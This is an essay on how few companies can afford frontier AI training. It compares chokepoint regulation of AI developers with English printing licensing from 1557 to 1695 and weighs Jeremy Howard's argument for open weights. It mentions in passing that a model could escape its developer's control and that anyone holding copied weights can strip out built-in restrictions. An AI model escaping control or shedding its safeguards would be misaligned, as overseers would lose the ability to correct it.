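# Few Producers of Frontier AI: What Concentrated Training Means for Regulation and for Open Release

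## What frontier training costs and how many firms can pay

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. Examples from late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Only a few companies can build such a model, because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, staff with scarce skills and a research budget that is now billions of dollars a year. Economists call a market with so few suppliers an oligopoly.

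People who work on AI policy draw different conclusions from this concentration. Some want governments to regulate the producers directly, since rules for five companies are easier to enforce than rules for every user. Others want developers to publish their models, so that neither a few firms nor the governments with power over them can decide who uses the technology. Still others think the oligopoly itself is the problem and favor competition law, utility regulation or publicly owned computing. How strong each argument is depends a good deal on what keeps other companies out.

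### Training, weights, compute and inference

A language model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's computers work through a huge body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. AI companies charge their customers by the million tokens. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

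A training run is one round of training, and the final run produces the model a company releases. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do inference without the developer, and can also train the model further to change its behaviour, so most leading developers keep their weights on their own or rented servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

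Developers measure compute, or computing power, in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Several laws and bills set the threshold for special duties at 10^26 training operations. The chips used are mostly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Because these differ in speed, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

### The price of a final run

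Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so the public figures are estimates, and many of them originate with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry. Epoch's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Its main method amortizes the purchase price of the chips, servers and network over the hardware's useful life, charges the run for the share it used, and adds the cost of electricity.

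Their other, cruder method is to multiply a run's chip-hours by the price at which a cloud company rents out chips. This gives figures about twice as high on average, because rental prices include the cloud company's overheads and profit. Many developers in the sample owned their hardware and didn't pay those prices. The choice of method affects the estimated cost much more than its growth rate. Amortized costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) and rental costs 2.6-fold. On that trend, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

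Which method is more accurate depends on whether the company rents or owns its hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips. For OpenAI, the rental figure, minus whatever discount a customer of its size can negotiate, is therefore probably closer to the actual cost.

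The newest reading of Epoch's database, a chart in the writer Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of early 2023, so the cost has about doubled each year, which is the bottom of the range from 2024. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour each. By the rental method, that comes to between $540 million and just over $1 billion. Halving it, in line with Epoch's average ratio, gives an amortized cost of roughly $270 million to $500 million. This is consistent with Poleg's figure, though both are rough estimates.

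Some well-placed people expected costs to rise faster than they have. The full version of Epoch's *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training runs would cost close to a billion dollars that year and up to ten billion within the following two. Costs fell short of that forecast partly because developers got more out of each operation. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind them. As Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, this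 is compatible with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

It is possible to put a rough price on 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars this way:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Pretraining with 10^26 operations would take about 110 million chip-hours and cost about $250 million, with a range of $120 million to $560 million. This order-of-magnitude estimate assumes chips with the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 15 to 35% of that peak and costing $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The central figures use the middle of both ranges. Newer chips lower the cost, while reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it uses chips less fully.

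A large bank, an oil company or a medium-sized state could afford the few hundred million dollars that a final training run costs. If that were the whole cost, there would be dozens of frontier developers.

### The research behind the run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and by Denain and Wu's estimate only 9.6% of it went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before committing to a big run, and models that never came out. Denain and Wu then compared this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

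All three companies spent most of the money on finding out what to train, though three is a small sample and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Its research compute for a year cost less than the middle estimate above for a single run of 10^26 operations. MiniMax and Z.ai are some distance behind the leaders and can learn from what the leaders have already tried, which is cheaper than running the same experiments themselves.

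At the frontier, research spending has grown much faster than the cost of a training run. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, while at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from an estimated $1.20 billion a year earlier. That $5.93 billion would pay for about a dozen final training runs at $500 million each. The category is loose because it includes staff using Claude for their daily work, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between research and training. The growth is clear, though. Josh You's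 *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

OpenAI's numbers are larger. Epoch AI puts its compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, triple the year before, and estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. If that split held in 2026, research would cost about $25 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in February at a little over $25 billion a year, roughly half of its compute commitment.

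An entrant that wants to match these companies must therefore plan to spend tens of billions of dollars a year for several years before it has a product that anyone would choose over theirs.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Research and training are fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) argues that entry is hard mainly because a developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, and pays the same whether the model then has a thousand users or a billion. Inference is a marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. It is small for each request, but the total grows with use.

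Average cost per unit is the fixed cost divided by the volume, plus the marginal cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $500 million to produce and $0.50 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 10^15 tokens spreads the $500 million over a billion units of a million tokens, which adds $0.50 to each and brings its average cost to $1.00 per million tokens. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the volume has to recover $5.00 per million tokens, so its average cost is $5.50. At a price of $2.00 per million tokens, the larger firm would make a profit of $1.00 and the smaller one would lose $3.50.

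| Tokens sold (illustrative) | Average cost per million tokens, fixed cost $500 million | Average cost per million tokens, fixed cost $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $5.50 | $50.50 |
| 10^15 | $1.00 | $5.50 |
| 10^16 | $0.55 | $1.00 |

The right-hand column accounts for research spending. A developer that has to recover $5 billion instead of $500 million needs ten times the sales to reach the same average cost. The smaller firm's cost disadvantage at any given sales volume grows in the same proportion.

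### Chips, staff, data and capital

Firms that can pay for chips still have to wait for them. The big cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and the industry still could not meet demand for compute. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds what its compute can supply, and that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A newcomer would have to wait behind existing buyers. Building its own data center would be no quicker or cheaper. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an up-front cost of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data center, and OpenAI already used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

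Staff are expensive too. Cottier and colleagues studied four older models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B) and found that research staff costs, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of development cost. Hardware made up 47 to 67%, and energy the small remainder. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that engineers need years to acquire the necessary skill, so a new company has to hire people who already work for the leaders and pay them well to move somewhere worse equipped. Much of what those people know is secret. OpenAI declined to publish even the size and architecture of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

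The data barrier is harder to measure. Public text is open to everyone, but Bruegel's study notes that developers are running short of high-quality text, and that the largest companies have signed licences with publishers that smaller ones may be unable to afford. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, models a feedback loop in which a company with more customers collects more data from use, improves its model and so wins more customers. In the model, the industry tips towards monopoly when the ratio between how strongly this data improves quality and how quickly it loses value exceeds a critical level. Vipra and Korinek judged in 2023 that these feedback effects were real but minor compared with economies of scale. The newer paper argues that training by feedback and on synthetic data has since raised the ratio. That is plausible, but the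 continued presence of several strong developers suggests that the ratio has not yet reached the critical level.

Recent evidence suggests that access to capital is less of an obstacle for the leading developers than one would guess. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors supplied for Anthropic's computing build-out, which Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Anthropic leases the TPUs from a company set up for the purpose, which borrowed $34.5 billion to buy them. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, guarantees $30 billion of this. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed remainder, which is also repaid last. Google gives similar support for the data centers. The market will therefore lend to a frontier developer on a vast scale, provided that a richer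 supplier guarantees most of the debt. A company without a leading model would first have to find such a supplier.

### Counting the frontier developers

How many companies are at the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. The strictest definition includes only the makers of the best public models, which are currently Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

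A count by computing resources gives five frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, 0.6 million. The ranking is uncertain (the range for DeepMind, for example, is 1.0 to 2.5 million), and so is how much of Google's and Meta's hardware serves their frontier work. All five are American or have an American parent; DeepMind began as a British company.

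Chinese developers count as frontier producers if one allows for a lag of some months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models on tests of cybersecurity skill. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, also belong in this group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* (2026) counts their models among the cheaper alternatives putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. The gap in revenue is much larger, as China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

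| Where one draws the line | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic (US) | 2 |
| Largest users of compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (US) | 5 |
| The same five, plus leading Chinese developers some months behind | adds Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (China) | 8 |

A legal threshold of 10^26 training operations would produce yet another list. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Such projections depend on outside estimates of training compute, which were too high in Anthropic's case. A list based on the threshold would also leave out several Claude models that were at the frontier when they were released.

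### Why the market concentrates, and why several firms remain

The standard economic analysis is a 2023 paper by the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra. They found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several, mainly because fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low. Economies of scope add to this tendency, because the same model, with small changes, can plan a holiday or check computer code, so a developer can spread one fixed cost over many industries. Scarce chips and staff also favour concentration. Korinek and Vipra expected a small number of leaders, with intense competition among the models behind them, and argued for antitrust scrutiny and utility-style regulation of the leaders.

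Evidence against the first part of the forecast soon appeared. When Korinek and Vipra made it, GPT-4 had no close rival. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 16 developers whose models had, by November 2024, passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking by users. Users comparing answers from the two best models would have preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Musk's xAI had gone from founding to third place in 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market. They did not withdraw their thesis, and warned that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later.

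The illustrative table shows why scale might not be decisive. With a fixed cost of $500 million, a company that raises its sales from 10^14 to 10^15 tokens saves $4.50 per million tokens. Beyond 10^16 tokens, further growth can save it at most five cents per million. If the market is big enough for several firms to reach that volume, the biggest gains little from being the biggest. The market has become very big. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August.

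The trouble with this argument is that the fixed cost grows with the market. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year before, and it used part of the proceeds to increase its research compute fivefold. When every leading firm does the same, a larger market funds larger research budgets and need not support more firms. This probably explains the industry's present structure better than either pure monopoly or open competition does. The market can support several companies, but the cost of joining them rises every year. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, however, falls over time.

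The shortage of chips also protects the smaller leaders. A natural monopolist must be able to serve the whole market, and for now no developer can, so the customers Anthropic turns away must look elsewhere. Some of the richest companies also have reasons to keep more than one developer in business. Google competes with Anthropic but guarantees the rent on Anthropic's data centers because it also wants to sell TPUs. SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its Llama models away when it was behind.

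The biggest change since 2024 is in pricing. Korinek and Vipra observed then that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until no margin is left. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A shortage of computing capacity seems a likelier cause than the leaders' models becoming less interchangeable, since a company that cannot supply its existing customers gains nothing by cutting prices to attract more. The next few years will test this explanation as new capacity arrives. By Tom's Hardware's tally, Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in outstanding orders for computing capacity, and it warns investors that its margins may shrink if the new hardware arrives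 before the revenue to pay for it.

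## How governments tried to control printing, and how model training differs

Because frontier training costs so much, a government that wants to control it has only a few companies to deal with. Writers on AI policy use the term "chokepoint regulation" for rules that target a stage of production few firms control, instead of every user. English governments used the same idea between 1557 and 1695, when they tried to control what people read by controlling who could print it. Unlike frontier training, printing was cheap, so they had to limit the number of printers by law.

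### A monopoly in return for policing

William Caxton brought printing to England in 1476, when he set up a press at Westminster. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and printers. From then on only its members, and people with a separate royal licence, could print anything for sale in England. Under the Company's own rules, a member who wanted to print a book got a licence from its wardens and entered the title in its register, after which no other member could print it. The Company's own court could fine offenders.

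Mary's preamble to the Stationers' charter blamed heretical and seditious books for disobedience to the Crown, and many historians have read the charter as a bargain in which the trade got a monopoly in return for watching the press for the government. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that anyone planned it so deliberately. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542, and a year after granting it, Mary still thought she needed a new proclamation against heretical books. The Protestant Elizabeth then confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Officials also read little before it went to press. Of about 1,600 entries in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record a licence from a bishop or other authority. The Crown relied mainly on treason statutes and on proclamations against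 particular books.

The bargain is much easier to see a generation later, when the trade itself was asking for it. Elizabeth had given favoured stationers the sole right to print whole classes of books, such as Bibles, law books, almanacs and Latin grammars. By 1577 no more than ten men held the most profitable titles. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008) describes how other printers, led by John Wolfe, printed the protected books anyway. Wolfe went to prison in 1582 for claiming that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the Queen commanded. He later admitted his error and received membership of the Company and a share in one of the privileges he had attacked.

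In May 1586 the privileged printers petitioned the Privy Council, the Queen's advisers. They argued that the first printer of a new book pays the author and the other expenses, while a rival who copies it pays none of these and can undercut him. AI developers face much the same problem with fixed costs. The printers also argued that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, but "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided." Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges, issued a decree that gave the Company most of what it wanted. David Harvey, a judge, argues that this decree and its successor of 1637 were chiefly trade regulation, made at the Company's request, and that historians have overrated the role of censorship. The petition supports him on the Company's motives. The government had a different motive, which was to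 control dangerous books. Seven of Elizabeth's eleven proclamations against them date from 1570 to 1583.

### The limits on presses and printers

Under the decree of 1586, every owner of a press had to register it with the Stationers' Company. Nobody could set up a press outside London, Oxford and Cambridge, and even there nobody could add a new one until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London judged that the "excessive multitude" of printers had shrunk enough. The decree also limited the number of apprentices, which cut the supply of future printers. The Company's wardens could search premises, saw an offender's press to pieces, melt down his type and return what was left to him.

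The decree of 1637 went further. Its text, collected by the lawyer John Rushworth in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, names twenty master printers who could run printing houses, in addition to the King's printers and those of the two universities. Each could keep two presses, or three if he had been Master or Upper Warden of the Company, so the twenty could legally have between 40 and 60 presses in total. Each also had to post a £300 bond as a guarantee that he would print only licensed books. An unauthorised printer faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London.

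Officials also tried to control the equipment at its source. Only four founders were allowed to cast type. Joiners, carpenters and smiths had to tell the Company whom they were making a press or its ironwork for. This was a rough seventeenth-century counterpart to export controls on chips.

The bond shows how artificial the shortage was. Plomer's *A Short History of English Printing* (1900) records that around 1625 the somewhat worn presses, type and woodcuts of an established London printer, Thomas Snodham, sold for £165. That was little more than half the sum the government later made a printer pledge for good behaviour.

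Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and the 1637 decree lapsed with it, but within two years Parliament was licensing books itself. After the monarchy returned, the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* restored most of the 1637 system, including the limit of twenty master printers and the £300 bond. Its drafters wrote in the preamble that there was no surer way to stop seditious books than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses". They let existing masters continue, relying on deaths to bring the number down to twenty, and exempted one printer, John Streater, by name.

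| Date | Legal limit or actual count |
|---|---|
| 1577 | About 175 printers harmed by royal privileges, by the complainants' own estimate |
| 1583 | 23 printing houses with 53 presses, in a survey of London |
| 1615 | Limit of 19 printers in London, besides the King's printers |
| 1637 | Limit of 20 master printers, with two or three presses each |
| 1649–50 | 67 printers in England signed bonds not to print seditious books |
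| 1662 | Limit of 20 master printers again |
| 1666 | 140 working printers in and around London, in a journeymen's pamphlet |
| 1724 | 75 printers in London and Westminster, after licensing had ended |

Several of these counts come from Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911), which describes the attempts to limit the trade as mostly ineffectual. The figures aren't directly comparable because their compilers counted different things. The 1577 estimate came from petitioners who had good reason to overestimate, and the 140 of 1666 probably includes employees. The 67 printers of 1649–50 are a better comparison, though some worked outside London. Less than a decade after the Star Chamber was abolished, England had about three times as many printers as the decree had allowed in London.

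### How control leaked

A printing press was a wooden frame with some ironwork, and a few people could take it apart and move it on a cart. In 1588 and 1589 someone using the name Martin Marprelate published seven tracts mocking the bishops. His first printer, Robert Waldegrave, had just lost his own press to the Stationers' Company. Sympathisers moved a secret press between country houses, mostly in the Midlands, until the authorities seized it near Manchester in August 1589. The last tract came out a month later, from another press.

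Most illegal printing was less adventurous. Plomer describes a history of Henry III that several London printers produced without a licence in the 1620s. One shop printed five sheets and another printed the sixth, so no single shop held the whole book. Printers also lied about where they worked. William Prynne's *Newes from Ipswich*, an attack on the bishops for which the Star Chamber fined him £5,000 in 1637, actually came from a London press.

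The limits on master printers also contributed to illegal printing. With only twenty masters, many journeymen (trained printers who worked for wages) could not find work. The drafters of the 1637 decree blamed unemployed journeymen for much of the secret printing "in corners", so they required every master to employ at least one, even if there was no work for him. Parliament passed a similar rule in 1662 and added at least three months in prison for journeymen who refused a job.

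Foreign presses were harder to reach. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) cites the historian Cyndia Clegg's count of books from continental presses, which averaged 31 a year in the five years before 1621 and rose to 59 in 1621, when English readers wanted news of the war in central Europe. The government responded by banning imports of books in English. From 1637, all other foreign books had to enter through the port of London, where a clergyman or scholar and an officer of the Company watched as the importer's bales were opened. The single port was the more practical measure because customs officers could search the bales there.

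The Company was also policing a trade from which its own members profited. In 1621 the printer Nicholas Okes produced 6,000 unlicensed copies of *Wither's Motto*, a satire that had angered the government. According to the witnesses whose statements Plomer quotes, the Master of the Company had promised to get Okes out of jail if he was sent there, and one of the wardens went on selling the book and asked for more. The witnesses may have been shifting the blame, but government officials clearly found such stories believable. Roger L'Estrange, whom Charles II made Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the Company's printers and booksellers were the people undermining the rules, and he complained for years about having to share the job of enforcement with them.

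### The end of licensing in 1695

The 1662 Act was temporary. Parliament renewed it several times, let it lapse in 1679 and revived it in 1685. When it came up for renewal in 1695, the House of Commons dropped it. The House of Lords tried to keep it, but gave way in April after the Commons sent a list of objections. The Act expired that May, ending the requirement to get a licence before printing.

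The Commons' objections, which Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) summarises, included surprisingly little about freedom of speech. The Commons did mention the danger of an oppressive new licenser. They also argued that the Act "in no wise answered the end for which it was made", and that the ordinary courts could still punish the author of a treasonable book. Most of their other objections were about trade. They said that the Act restrained business, and that the Company had abused its position and held a monopoly over the classical authors.

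Much of this came from the philosopher John Locke, who had been writing to his friend Edward Clarke, the member of Parliament who carried the objections to the Lords. Locke bought Latin books and thought them overpriced and badly printed, for which he blamed a "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Free Speech History's *1695* also quotes his argument from principle, that a man should be free to print whatever he may say and answer for it afterwards if it breaks the law.

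Complaints about the monopoly went back at least to 1644, when John Milton told Parliament that it had fallen for a fraud by "monopolizers in the trade of bookselling", according to Open Book Collective's *Privilege and Property*. But Parliament went on licensing for another half century. By the 1690s, however, the people losing money had organised. History of Information's *The End of Pre-Publication Censorship Stimulates Newspapers and Other Publishing in England* describes a petition of February 1693 in which independent printers and booksellers said the Act stopped them from doing business.

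An EBSCO article describes a flood of imported books, pamphlets from outside London and unlicensed newspapers soon after the Act lapsed. *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (2017) also reports a surge in piracy. The Stationers lobbied for new protection and in 1710 got the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law. The trade kept a form of property in books without the duty to police them. The government could still prosecute printers after publication, but it no longer had a chokepoint for stopping works before they were printed.

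### Cinar's study of who shaped the rules

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, the legal scholar Ali Ekber Cinar (2025) examines the period from the 1470s to 1710 with today's technology rules in mind and finds four patterns. Rulers supported the press at first and restricted it when it threatened them. Interest groups shaped the rules through their dealings with one another, and the outcome depended on whether they competed or joined forces. When they joined forces, as the Crown and the Company did, only an outside shock corrected the result. Economic power decided who had influence.

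He concludes that a group needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules, and that preventing monopoly and censorship took a wide mix of groups. In McGill University's announcement of the study, *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he applies the first conclusion to the present, saying that big technology companies now influence AI rules as the stationers once influenced printing rules.

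The lesson about money and a stake fits 1586 very well but 1695 less well. Locke had a reader's stake in the book trade and a friend in the Commons, but no great economic weight. The need for an outside shock is also doubtful. The Star Chamber fell in 1641, during Parliament's quarrel with Charles I, but licensing was back by 1643, and a vote in an ordinary session of Parliament finally ended it. Cinar is careful not to claim too much for the study, which covers one country's history, mostly from secondary sources. He offers it as a way to notice recurring patterns, not as a policy recipe. I would trust it most on the narrow point that a regulator who depends on the regulated firms for enforcement should expect them to ask for something in return.

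### Printing and training compared

People who oppose licensing AI often cite the printing press. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, for example, compares OpenAI's 2023 call for licences to Elizabeth I's printing privileges, and concludes that governments cannot hold back the flow of knowledge for long. Whether that conclusion holds for AI depends on why control of printing failed and how many of those reasons apply to training a model.

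| | Printing in England, 1557–1695 | Frontier training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | £165 for a used printing house | About $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data center, or hundreds of millions of dollars to rent chips for one final run |
| Number of producers | 20 by law, at times far more in fact | Five to eight, with no legal limit |
| Hiding production | A press fits on a cart | A run can take 100,000 chips for three or four months |
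| Supply from abroad | Dozens of titles a year, by ship | Chinese open-weight models some months behind the best, by download |
| Copying the product | Set the type again, buy paper and print | Copy a file |

The cost of equipment matters most because it determines the number of producers. The Crown limited the trade to twenty printers when hundreds of people could have entered it, and then had to enforce that limit against journeymen working on borrowed presses. The number of frontier developers stays small without enforcement because the equipment is so expensive. Unlike a limit set by Parliament, however, this one would disappear if the equipment became cheap.

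Training is also much harder to hide than printing. A developer needs a large site, a lot of electricity and chips from a few suppliers, often ordered more than a year ahead. A regulator therefore has places to look that the wardens of the Stationers' Company never had. But an inspector who finds the building can't tell from that alone what its computers are doing, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' requests. A developer could also divide the work so that no single run reaches the legal threshold, much as a book could be split between two shops.

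The licensers also had more to review than a regulator of frontier models would. Between 1576 and 1640 the Stationers' register recorded an average of 147 titles a year, and by one estimate it missed at least three in ten of the books that London printers produced. In 1585 only 13% of the registered titles had an official licence. A small agency could closely examine each of the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expected to be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

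So far the comparison favours the regulator, but supply from abroad is harder to control for models than it was for books. English officials could make all foreign books pass through one port, and an edition of a thousand or so copies took up space in a ship. A model's weights can cross a border as an ordinary download, with no cargo to inspect, and thousands of people can fetch them on the first day.

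The two technologies differ most in copying. A pirate who wanted to reprint a book had to set every page again and pay for the paper, so his copies cost nearly as much as the originals. The authorities could often find and burn a good part of an edition, as the 1637 decree required for seditious books. A copy of a model's weights is exact and costs almost nothing, and nobody can collect all the copies once they are out. Anyone with a copy can also remove restrictions the developer built in. Unlike books, the largest models need expensive servers to use, which leaves some control over inference, but not much, because many companies rent out servers.

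Locke's rule that people could print first and answer for it later made sense for books because a court could punish the printer and the harm from one pamphlet was usually limited. A court can also punish a developer for publishing weights, but the weights stay public. Any control over what a model can do therefore has to come before publication, during training or in the testing that follows. It also has to guard against theft, since a stolen copy spreads as easily as one the developer released. A regulator of frontier AI would find the producers more easily than the Stationers did, but would have much more trouble recovering from a single mistake.

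### Howard's argument from the Enlightenment

The best-known historical argument for wide access to AI starts from a later period. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, made it in response to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developing frontier models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that such rules would make the world less safe if AI became as powerful as the white paper warned.

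Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that no one can guarantee that a person who has it will not misuse it. Guaranteeing safety would therefore require keeping the model itself from the public and letting people use it only through a narrow service. The few people inside the companies would then have a far more powerful tool than everyone else. If AI becomes very powerful, Howard thinks, anyone who cares about money or power will find this gap unbearable. They will try to steal the weights, which are only numbers and easy to copy, join the companies or agencies that control them, or train their own models. He put the cost of GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which thousands of large firms and most governments could afford.

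He thought limits on compute would not stop them. Training used the same kind of chips as computer games, and there was more computing power in gaming machines than in AI. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@home. A government would have to watch everyone's computer to prevent that.

Howard writes that for most of the past, people gave power to an elite in return for safety, and societies kept education and political rights for the few. Enlightenment thinkers took the opposite risk and trusted the public with schooling and the vote, and he thinks the results proved them right. He then asks, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" Most people, he argues, are not criminals and would use it to build things and defend themselves. He points to open-source software, which runs most of the web. He concludes that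 governments should regulate risky uses and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, but leave development alone.

Weights are easy to copy whether five companies make them or five hundred. Howard's concern about a gap between insiders and everyone else is more serious with few producers, but it would apply even without government rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose to keep their best weights private. The case for regulating how models are used also doesn't depend on the number of producers, though such regulation is harder because nobody can recall published weights.

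Other steps in the argument depend on there being many producers, and these have held up poorly. The claim that thousands of firms could train their own models is based on the cost of one final training run and leaves out the far larger cost of the research behind it. Howard's point does hold for a firm content to be a year or two behind, which could train a model for much less. Volunteers with gaming computers have not trained frontier models either. Training needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. The leading models of 2026 all come from companies with large data centers.

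Open-source software is a weaker precedent than it looks, for a similar reason. Linux grew because thousands of programmers could each write a small piece at home and give it away. Nobody can contribute to a frontier training run that way. The public benefits from being able to study, adapt and improve an open model, but someone has to pay to train it first, and so far that has mostly been a large company that could stop releasing models at any time.

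The Enlightenment comparison has the same gap. After 1695 books could spread without any particular printer's cooperation, because an author refused by one printer could go to another, and by 1724 London and Westminster had 75 printers. Wide access to the best AI would depend on a handful of companies deciding to publish their models, or on a government requiring them to.

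## The case for regulating the few producers

The small number of frontier developers weakens Howard's case for open access, and others see it as the best reason to regulate those developers directly. Supporters of regulation worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out large cyberattacks, or that it could escape its developer's control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of these risks depends on the developers' choices, such as which safeguards to install, how to test them and whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, governments can do the most good by checking those choices at the companies, and can mostly leave alone the people and businesses that use the models.

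Supporters of this view include academics, members of Congress from both parties and Amodei, who runs one of the companies the rules would cover. They agree more on whom to regulate than on how strictly to do it. Some would only require developers to publish their safety plans, while others would let officials stop a training run.

### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why regulating the few producers is feasible. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell, install and power. The paper identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs, and the supply of AI chips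 shows how each works in practice.

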